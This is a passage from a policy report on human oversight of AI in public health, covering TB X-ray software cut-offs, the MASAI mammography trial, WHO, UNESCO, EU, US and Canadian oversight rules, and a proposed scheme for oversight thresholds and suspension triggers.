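Many products come without a recommended cut-off, so each programme has to find its own. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for doing so. A programme collects X-rays and laboratory results from local people, calculates the accuracy of each possible cut-off, and compares the missed cases, unnecessary tests and costs.

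The right cut-off can differ even for the same version of the software. Scott and colleagues needed a cut-off of 5 to find 90% of cases, while the figure was 9 in a survey in neighbouring Lesotho. An earlier South African study suggested 20, but it compared the software with a radiologist's opinion instead of a laboratory test. A new version of the software may also need a new cut-off.

Calibration takes considerable work. Scott and colleagues used the toolkit's method to calculate that they needed at least 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. In a community where 1% of people have the disease, a programme would have to test about 13,800 people to find 138 cases. Using stored X-rays from clinic patients with known results is quicker, but these patients tend to have more advanced disease that is easier to see.

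A Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, took a simpler approach. Staff began with a cut-off score of 25 because it would refer about 35% of people for a sputum test, the same share as the project's radiologists had referred (Min, 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*). Within two weeks referrals reached 37.5%, and staff raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later, they reviewed the results, listened to health workers and others involved, and raised it to 32.

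The last change shows the trade-off in a working programme. Before it, the project referred 32.6% of the people screened and diagnosed 4.9%. Afterwards it referred fewer than 25% and diagnosed 4.2%. For every 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer tests and seven fewer diagnoses. The programme avoided about 11 tests for each diagnosis lost, compared with 150 for each case lost in the invented district.

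On these figures, the final cut-off in Manila looks hard to justify unless the project could not process more tests. But the comparison is rough, since tuberculosis may have been less common among the people screened in the later months. Staff could have checked by testing a random sample of people who scored between 28 and 32. Min reports that the adjustments improved efficiency and users' confidence, but neither measures how many cases the project missed.

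A programme can also set different cut-offs for different people. *Performance of Universal and Stratified Computer-Aided Detection Thresholds* analysed the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda with another product, qXR. Cut-offs that varied by age and sex raised the estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%, or about two more cases detected in every hundred, with no loss of specificity. The gain is small, and officials would have to explain to the public why a woman and a man with the same score receive different advice.

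Interviews in Tondo covered whether people trust the software. Carnimeo, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, reports that staff found it let them screen more people. Community participants had mixed views on the reliability of "high-tech" tools and wanted the project to fit local health needs. Someone who doubts the result may not return for the sputum test, even if the score is accurate.

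### Keeping a human reader for some images

Programmes with a few trained readers can combine them with software, and WHO's toolkit describes several ways to do this. A reader can check only the X-rays that the software flags, or both can read every image, with either able to refer someone for a test. The table applies these combinations to the same 10,000 people, assuming that software and reader each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% and that their mistakes are unrelated.

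| Arrangement | X-rays a person reads | Cases found | Sputum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 90 | 3,060 |
| A person must confirm each flagged X-ray | 3,060 | 81 | 972 |
| Both read everything, and either can refer | 10,000 | 99 | 5,148 |

Requiring a person to approve each referral cuts the number of tests by two-thirds but misses nine more cases, because the reader can overrule the software's correct warnings and never sees the cases the software missed. The arrangement that finds the most cases needs a person to read every image, so it saves no reading time. In practice, software and readers often miss the same faint signs of disease, so real figures would be closer to those for software alone.

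Another arrangement in the toolkit lets the software refer people directly while a reader rechecks all the flagged X-rays and, for example, 10% of the normal ones. With the lower cut-off, the software clears 6,940 people, and a 10% sample of 694 would contain on average one of the ten missed cases. Over time, the sample can show that the software is missing too many cases, but it will find few of the patients who were missed.

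The largest test of a mixed arrangement comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

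Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI in a trial reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. If every woman had received a single reading, the reduction would have been 50%, so roughly one woman in eight must have had a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial tested reducing human readings rather than replacing radiologists.

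The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. If a method saved time by overlooking cancers, interval cancers would increase. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

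There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University reported in its headline as "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still meets the standard the researchers set in advance, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with the new method. The safest conclusion is that the AI group did about as well or better with far less reading.

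The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The reported sensitivities imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

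The MASAI trial is stronger evidence than the Delphi evaluation because it assigned women at random and followed them to see which cancers the screening had missed. It also measured how radiologists and the software performed together, so its results include the effects of any deference to the software. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but MASAI tested a more accurate product in ordinary use, and any deference there did not outweigh the benefits.

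MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so the trial cannot show how many cancers the remaining radiologist caught or how many correct warnings that radiologist dismissed. The result may also depend on Sweden's radiologists and on the software version used. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening. They could give a random sample of low-scoring mammograms a second reading and count the cancers that the first radiologist and the software both missed.

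## What guidelines require and how to set thresholds

Official texts on AI differ in how they define human oversight and whom they bind. WHO published guidance on AI for health in 2021 and extended it to large multimodal models in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024). UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers every sector. The European Union's AI Act, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and United States memorandum M-25-21 impose duties on public bodies.

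| Text | Whom it binds | Main demand for human oversight | Language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance, 2021 | Nobody; it advises governments, developers and health services | People keep full control of health systems and medical decisions | Developers should allow for differences in language and communication |
| WHO guidance, 2024 | Nobody | The same principles, plus independent audits of models in large-scale use | Warns that suppliers may update models only for use in high-income countries |
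| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody; member states apply it voluntarily | People stay responsible and, as a rule, do not leave life and death decisions to AI | Governments should examine how automated translation affects the nuances of language |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems | Trained people can understand, override and stop the system | Data must suit the place of use, but the Act sets no language test |
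| Canada's directive | Federal departments | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four levels | Departments analyse effects by gender and other identity factors |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight and a fail-safe suited to "high-impact" uses | No separate standard for cultural fit |

### International guidance

Full control of a health system could mean approving each output or setting limits in advance. WHO's 2021 guidance recommends points of human supervision during a system's development and after health services start using it. Either a reviewer who approves each output or a person over the loop who sets limits could provide this supervision, so the guidance does not settle which reading of Sreya's "non-negotiable" is correct. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

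UNESCO's recommendation is stricter about diagnosis and treatment, where it says people should make the final decision. WHO's tuberculosis recommendation is compatible with this only because software that reads an X-ray selects people for a further test and does not diagnose them. Vaccine allocation can affect who dies, so UNESCO's rule on life and death decisions would leave that choice to people, but it might still allow software to apply criteria they had chosen.

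The recommendation also says that oversight can include "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. None of the other six texts comes closer to the community authority that Abulibdeh and colleagues want. But Chassang and colleagues note that the main international guidelines do not focus on public health, and neither WHO nor UNESCO specifies how a ministry should share a decision with the people it affects.

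### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that facilities adopt override protocols and name qualified staff for each high-risk system.

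Oversight should be proportionate to the risk. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* illustrates this with software that reads prostate scans, rules out disease in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a person. Staff must also be able to send any case to a radiologist, for example because the image is poor, and should record the reason.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, prioritise emergency calls and triage emergency patients. Medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale also count as high-risk, and these would normally include software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The list does not mention outbreak forecasts, the allocation of vaccines among districts or health messages.

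These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 50 is more relevant to health messages. It requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest to label the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It is unclear whether a machine translation of a vaccine page counts as such text. If it does, a health department would have to either label the page or have someone review it and take editorial responsibility, and could not simply disclaim responsibility as Virginia's did.

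Colbert, Druga and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy AI in Health* that legal compliance does not guarantee that a system works equally well for everyone. One of their examples is Vara AI, certified software that supports radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme. They found no public evidence of how well it performs for different ethnic or socioeconomic groups, and report that women were not told about the software's role. Because the Act's high-risk duties have not begun, this is better evidence of gaps in the older medical device rules than of a failure of the Act.

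Adding a human decision-maker can also weaken the legal position of the person affected by the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing". If an official formally makes the decision, those safeguards may no longer apply, even if the official accepts every score the system produces.

### US rules on high-impact AI

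Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes diagnosing patients.

For such uses, federal agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they had to stop using systems that fell short unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

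The memorandum does not bind state or local health departments, which run much of American public health. Even for a federal agency, a translated vaccine page might not count as high-impact, because it gives advice rather than making a decision about the reader. The rules are therefore stronger for software used to make decisions about individuals than for software used to advise a whole population.

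### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's directive has the most detailed system for matching oversight to the stakes. It covers software that makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, and that a system remains covered even if an officer makes the final decision.

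The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that the department completes and publishes before using a system. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score before calculating this percentage.

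| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and reversible | Software alone | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone | Documentation | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's most senior official |
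| IV | 76–100% | Very serious, irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties increase with the level. From Level II, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it. A general explanation of common results is enough at lower levels, but at higher levels the department must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

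These requirements come from the 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The scoring page, updated in May 2026, still uses the same four levels.

Suppose a department wants software to decide which arriving travellers must quarantine, and the department's answers produce a risk score of 92 out of 169 points. That is 54%, which puts the system at Level III, so an officer must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score, which lowers the score to 78.2 points, or 46%. The system would then be at Level II, and the directive would let the software decide alone, although wrongly confining a healthy traveller to a hotel would have the same effect on that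 traveller.

The argument for the deduction is that the safeguards may make such a mistake less likely. But consultation, one of the most useful safeguards for a culturally sensitive decision, is worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 (87%) and qualify for the full deduction.

Adding up points can also hide a single very serious risk. The questions on impact, which include whether the decision is reversible, are worth at most 52 points. A system with the maximum impact score and no other risk points would score 31% and be rated Level II. In practice it would probably gain points elsewhere, but a total can still fall below Level III when one answer alone should require a human decision.

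The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has never checked how its software performs for a minority could therefore score lower, and so appear safer, than one that checked and found a problem.

The directive covers decisions about individual clients and excludes many decisions about populations. The government encourages departments to follow it voluntarily for systems that support policy decisions, which would probably include how to divide vaccine between regions. The directive also excludes chatbots that only direct people to government websites.

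The 2023 text requires training but does not require a department to test whether its officers catch the software's mistakes. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. The records would also help a department learn whether its reviewers make a difference.

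### Four conditions for effective oversight

The legal texts give overseers powers, but reviewers also need working conditions that let them use those powers. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised by Duke Health, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. They want organisations to provide for these from the time they buy a system until they retire it.

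**Knowledge.** The commentary refers to knowledge of the system, but the reviewer of a culturally sensitive message also needs to know the audience, as the Mumbai chatbot's errors showed. Training helps only to a point. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), a scholar named Price argues that medical schools will gradually reduce gaps in clinicians' knowledge of AI, but that automation bias will persist under pressure.

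**Time.** A ministry can calculate how many staff it needs to meet this condition. If checking a chatbot reply properly takes three minutes, a nurse with six hours for the task can check 120 replies a day. The measles campaign receives 10,000 questions a day, so checking every reply would take 84 nurses. Five nurses could check only 600, so a ministry with that many must either restrict what the chatbot answers or accept that most replies will go out unchecked.

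A reviewer should have the authority to hold back an output without first persuading the manager who bought the software. Luis Oyola, who warned Virginia about its translations, lacked that authority.

**Ability to intervene.** The reviewer needs a working control to stop the system and something to use in its place. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. Vaccination campaigns also need a fallback, because a supply manager who can switch off the delivery software but has no paper list of clinics will hesitate to switch it off.

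All four conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not prove that oversight works. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had training, time and full authority to reject GPT-4o's advice, and wrong advice still reduced their scores. An agency should therefore also test its reviewers.

### A framework for public health executives

Someone also has to decide whether an agency should adopt a system at all. Ige and Fakuade (2026), in *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health*, argue that heads of agencies should not delegate this to technical staff. Ige works at Chicago's public health department. Their framework consists of questions in eight domains:

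- whether AI is necessary for the decision and suits a population-level purpose;
- whether the data are complete, current and representative of local people;
- whether the agency can explain recommendations to decision-makers and communities;
- how it will monitor bias and effects on access to services;
- who approves the system, and who can suspend or withdraw it;
- which laws and privacy rules apply;
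- whether staff, equipment and incident procedures are ready;
- who checks for errors after launch and makes the final decision to override or stop.

The first question is useful because most commercial health AI is built to predict risks for individual patients. A hospital tool that predicts which patients will return might be little help to an agency deciding which neighbourhoods need a prevention programme. To answer the question about suspension, an agency has to name someone before trouble starts.

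The framework does not set thresholds for acceptable answers, so two executives could ask the same question about local data, receive the same answer and make opposite decisions. Ige and Fakuade call for "final human authority at all times" without specifying when that means approving each output. They also suggest that chatbots could be lower risk if they are transparent and use defined sources. That may be true for chatbots that answer questions about clinic opening hours, but the Mumbai chatbot used selected medical documents and still gave its misleading answer about condoms and HIV.

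Their statement that the EU AI Act classifies most population-health AI as high-risk is also too broad, because the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out much of the work that public health agencies do. An executive who relied on that statement might expect the Act's protections where they do not apply.

### Where qualified staff are scarce

The shortage of reviewers affects clinical tools as well as chatbots. In remote parts of Nigeria, health workers have used an app called Ubenwa to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around birth, when no specialist was available. A law that required a specialist to approve each result would make the app useless there.

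One alternative is to move oversight from the clinic to the state. A regulator would test and certify the system before use, monitor it afterwards and provide a remedy for people it harms. Supporters base this on the human right to benefit from scientific progress, which obliges governments to make useful technology accessible and safe. WHO takes a similar approach to tuberculosis software, with experts assessing the product once so that clinics do not need a person to read every image.

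This is persuasive for tasks that have a clear correct answer and are similar across many clinics. It is less persuasive for health messages, because a national regulator cannot certify in advance how a village will understand a future rumour. Countries with too few doctors may also have too few people who can evaluate AI, so poorer communities could end up with unsupervised software, justified as a way to expand access.

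A reasonable compromise is to compare the software with the care people would otherwise receive. If no specialist is available, an imperfect tool may be better than nothing. The government should then have to show that the tool works locally, provide a further test or referral for people it flags, and pay for regular audits. Without these conditions, a staff shortage would become a reason to lower safety standards.

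### A scheme for setting oversight thresholds

The following scheme is this report's own synthesis of the official texts and the evidence on reviewers. No health authority has adopted or tested it. A ministry should apply it to each decision separately, since one system can make both trivial and dangerous decisions. It asks four questions:

1. Has the system met a written standard in tests on the local population and in its language?
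2. Does the right answer depend on contested values or local meaning?
3. Could the output restrict someone's liberty or deny them access to care?
4. Could an error do serious harm before anyone can reverse it?

| Answer | Assignment | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| "No" or "unknown" to question 1 | No use | Staff decide without the software and may test it in the background |
| "Yes" to question 2 | Joint decision with the community | Officials and affected people agree on the rule or wording before the software applies it |
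| "Yes" to question 3 or 4 | Approval by a qualified person | A reviewer who has passed a test with known errors checks each such output |
| "Yes" to question 1 and "no" to the rest | Automation with audit | A named official checks samples and overall results |

A decision that meets the conditions for both joint decision and individual approval needs both. For example, a community might help set the rules for home quarantine, but an official would still have to justify each order. A good answer to one question cannot offset a bad answer to another, as it can in Canada's scoring, and an unknown answer counts against the system.

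*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls background testing "silent deployment". The software runs on real cases, but staff do not see its outputs. The ministry can then compare the outputs with what happened, without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes.

The written standard needs a number, such as how many readers from the intended audience must understand a translated message on its own. If ten readers all understand it, as much as 26% of the audience could still misunderstand it, at 95% confidence. If 60 readers all understand it, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Requiring 60 readers is sensible for the main advice in a national campaign but excessive for a parking notice.

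Making a decision jointly means more than asking a panel for comments. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on clinical AI, calls for institutions to specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what authority to reverse it. The viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh adds a reason to use several reviewers. It argues that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face more than one kind of disadvantage, such as poor women from a minority group.

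The community's authority should have limits, however. Its members can reject a word as insulting or argue that remote villages should come first, but they should not be able to change a vaccine's dose or remove a warning sign from advice to pregnant women. Similarly, health workers should not overrule local people about what a phrase means.

The requirement for approval by a qualified person also needs an exception. When the only reason for requiring it is the risk of serious harm, a ministry could drop individual approval if tests show that review makes results worse, or if no qualified reviewer exists and the software improves on the available care. The ministry would still need audits and some way to catch errors later. The exception should not apply to orders that restrict liberty, because the person affected is owed a reason from someone who can reconsider the order.

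### When to suspend a system

A threshold set before launch can become outdated. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, because patients, disease rates or the incoming data change. It recommends tracking performance in different groups, missing values and override rates. A ministry could turn these measures into triggers for suspension:

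- a message reverses medical advice or causes a confirmed serious injury;
- performance falls below the written standard for any group that the ministry named in advance;
- the supplier changes the model, or the ministry extends it to a new language or population, before a new local test;
- an important field goes blank for many people, as with the residents' locations at Stanford;
- reviewers stop finding errors that audits show are there;
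- no qualified reviewer is available, or the queue is too long for an urgent case;
- the community members who agreed to the rule withdraw their agreement.

Where possible, a suspension should cover only the affected part of the system. If one sentence on a Spanish page is wrong, staff can withdraw that page while the chatbot continues to give clinic addresses. A named official must be able to suspend the affected part the same day and have a replacement ready, such as approved text or a telephone line.

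An error-rate trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose a ministry accepts wrong answers to 2% of minor questions and audits 200 replies a month, so it should expect about four errors in each audit. If it suspends the chatbot at nine or more, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once every four years. If the true error rate rises to 6%, each monthly audit has about an 85% chance of triggering one. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but interrupt the service more often.

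### Three uses under the scheme

The statements in a translated vaccine notice need different levels of oversight. A clinic's address has a clear meaning, so software that has passed a test in that language can translate it, subject to an audit. Statements about whether people must have the vaccine, or whether they should, call for a joint decision because their meaning depends on how readers understand particular words. In Virginia, a few Spanish speakers and a health worker could have agreed on the wording of these statements before the campaign and reused it on every page. If nobody has tested the software in a language, the ministry should not publish automated translations of medical advice in that language, but could print the number of an interpreter service.

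In tuberculosis X-ray screening, setting the software's cut-off and reading each image are separate decisions. The cut-off is partly a value judgement, so health officials should choose it with people from the communities they screen. When reading images, the software may cause serious harm by clearing someone who is sick, so by default a qualified reader would approve its readings. But having the reader confirm only the X-rays it flags can miss more cases than using the software alone. A programme that has calibrated the software locally could use the exception and let it read alone, with sputum tests for a random sample of the people it clears.

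The software must also meet the standard in the groups most at risk. If it misses TB in too many people with HIV, the programme should send everyone with HIV for a sputum test, whatever their X-ray score. This use of the software does not extend to children under 15, whom WHO's recommendation leaves out.

**Vaccine allocation** starts with a dispute about values, so the ministry and district representatives should agree on the allocation rule in advance. Software can then apply the rule if the register has passed a check for missing groups. If the register omitted the nomadic families, it would fail, and the ministry would first have to count them or reserve doses for them. If the software decides which individuals get a dose, an official should also review each refusal.

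### Cases without a clear answer

The scheme has no rule for whose view should prevail when members of a community disagree. For example, elders may object to a message about contraception that young women want. Giving the elders a veto would let them withhold information from the people who need it, but ignoring them could turn families against the whole programme. The ministry could let the elders influence the wording while guaranteeing that women receive the facts. That compromise is itself a value judgement, and some communities will reject it.

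Emergencies create a conflict between speed and testing. Suppose an outbreak reaches people who speak a language for which there is no tested software and no available translator. Requiring tested software would rule out an automated translation, but an imperfect warning to boil water might prevent more illness than no warning. A short message with a picture and a telephone number is probably worth the risk. The case for using untested software is much weaker for advice about an unfamiliar vaccine, where a wrong word could damage trust for years.

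Some populations may be too small to ever provide the evidence that strict standards require. A language with 300 speakers might not have 60 people willing to test each notice, and a clinic serving them would take decades to find enough tuberculosis cases to calibrate its software. Applying strict standards would exclude these groups from tools that others use, but lowering the standards would expose them to errors that nobody can measure. Working with a trusted speaker is often the best substitute for the missing evidence, but it depends heavily on that person's judgement.

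The scheme also depends on software recognising sensitive questions, and it can miss those phrased with euphemisms such as "cleaning". Sending every ambiguous message to a nurse would catch more of these questions but might overwhelm the service. The ministry would have to decide how many missed questions to accept, and the women most likely to use indirect language would bear most of the risk.
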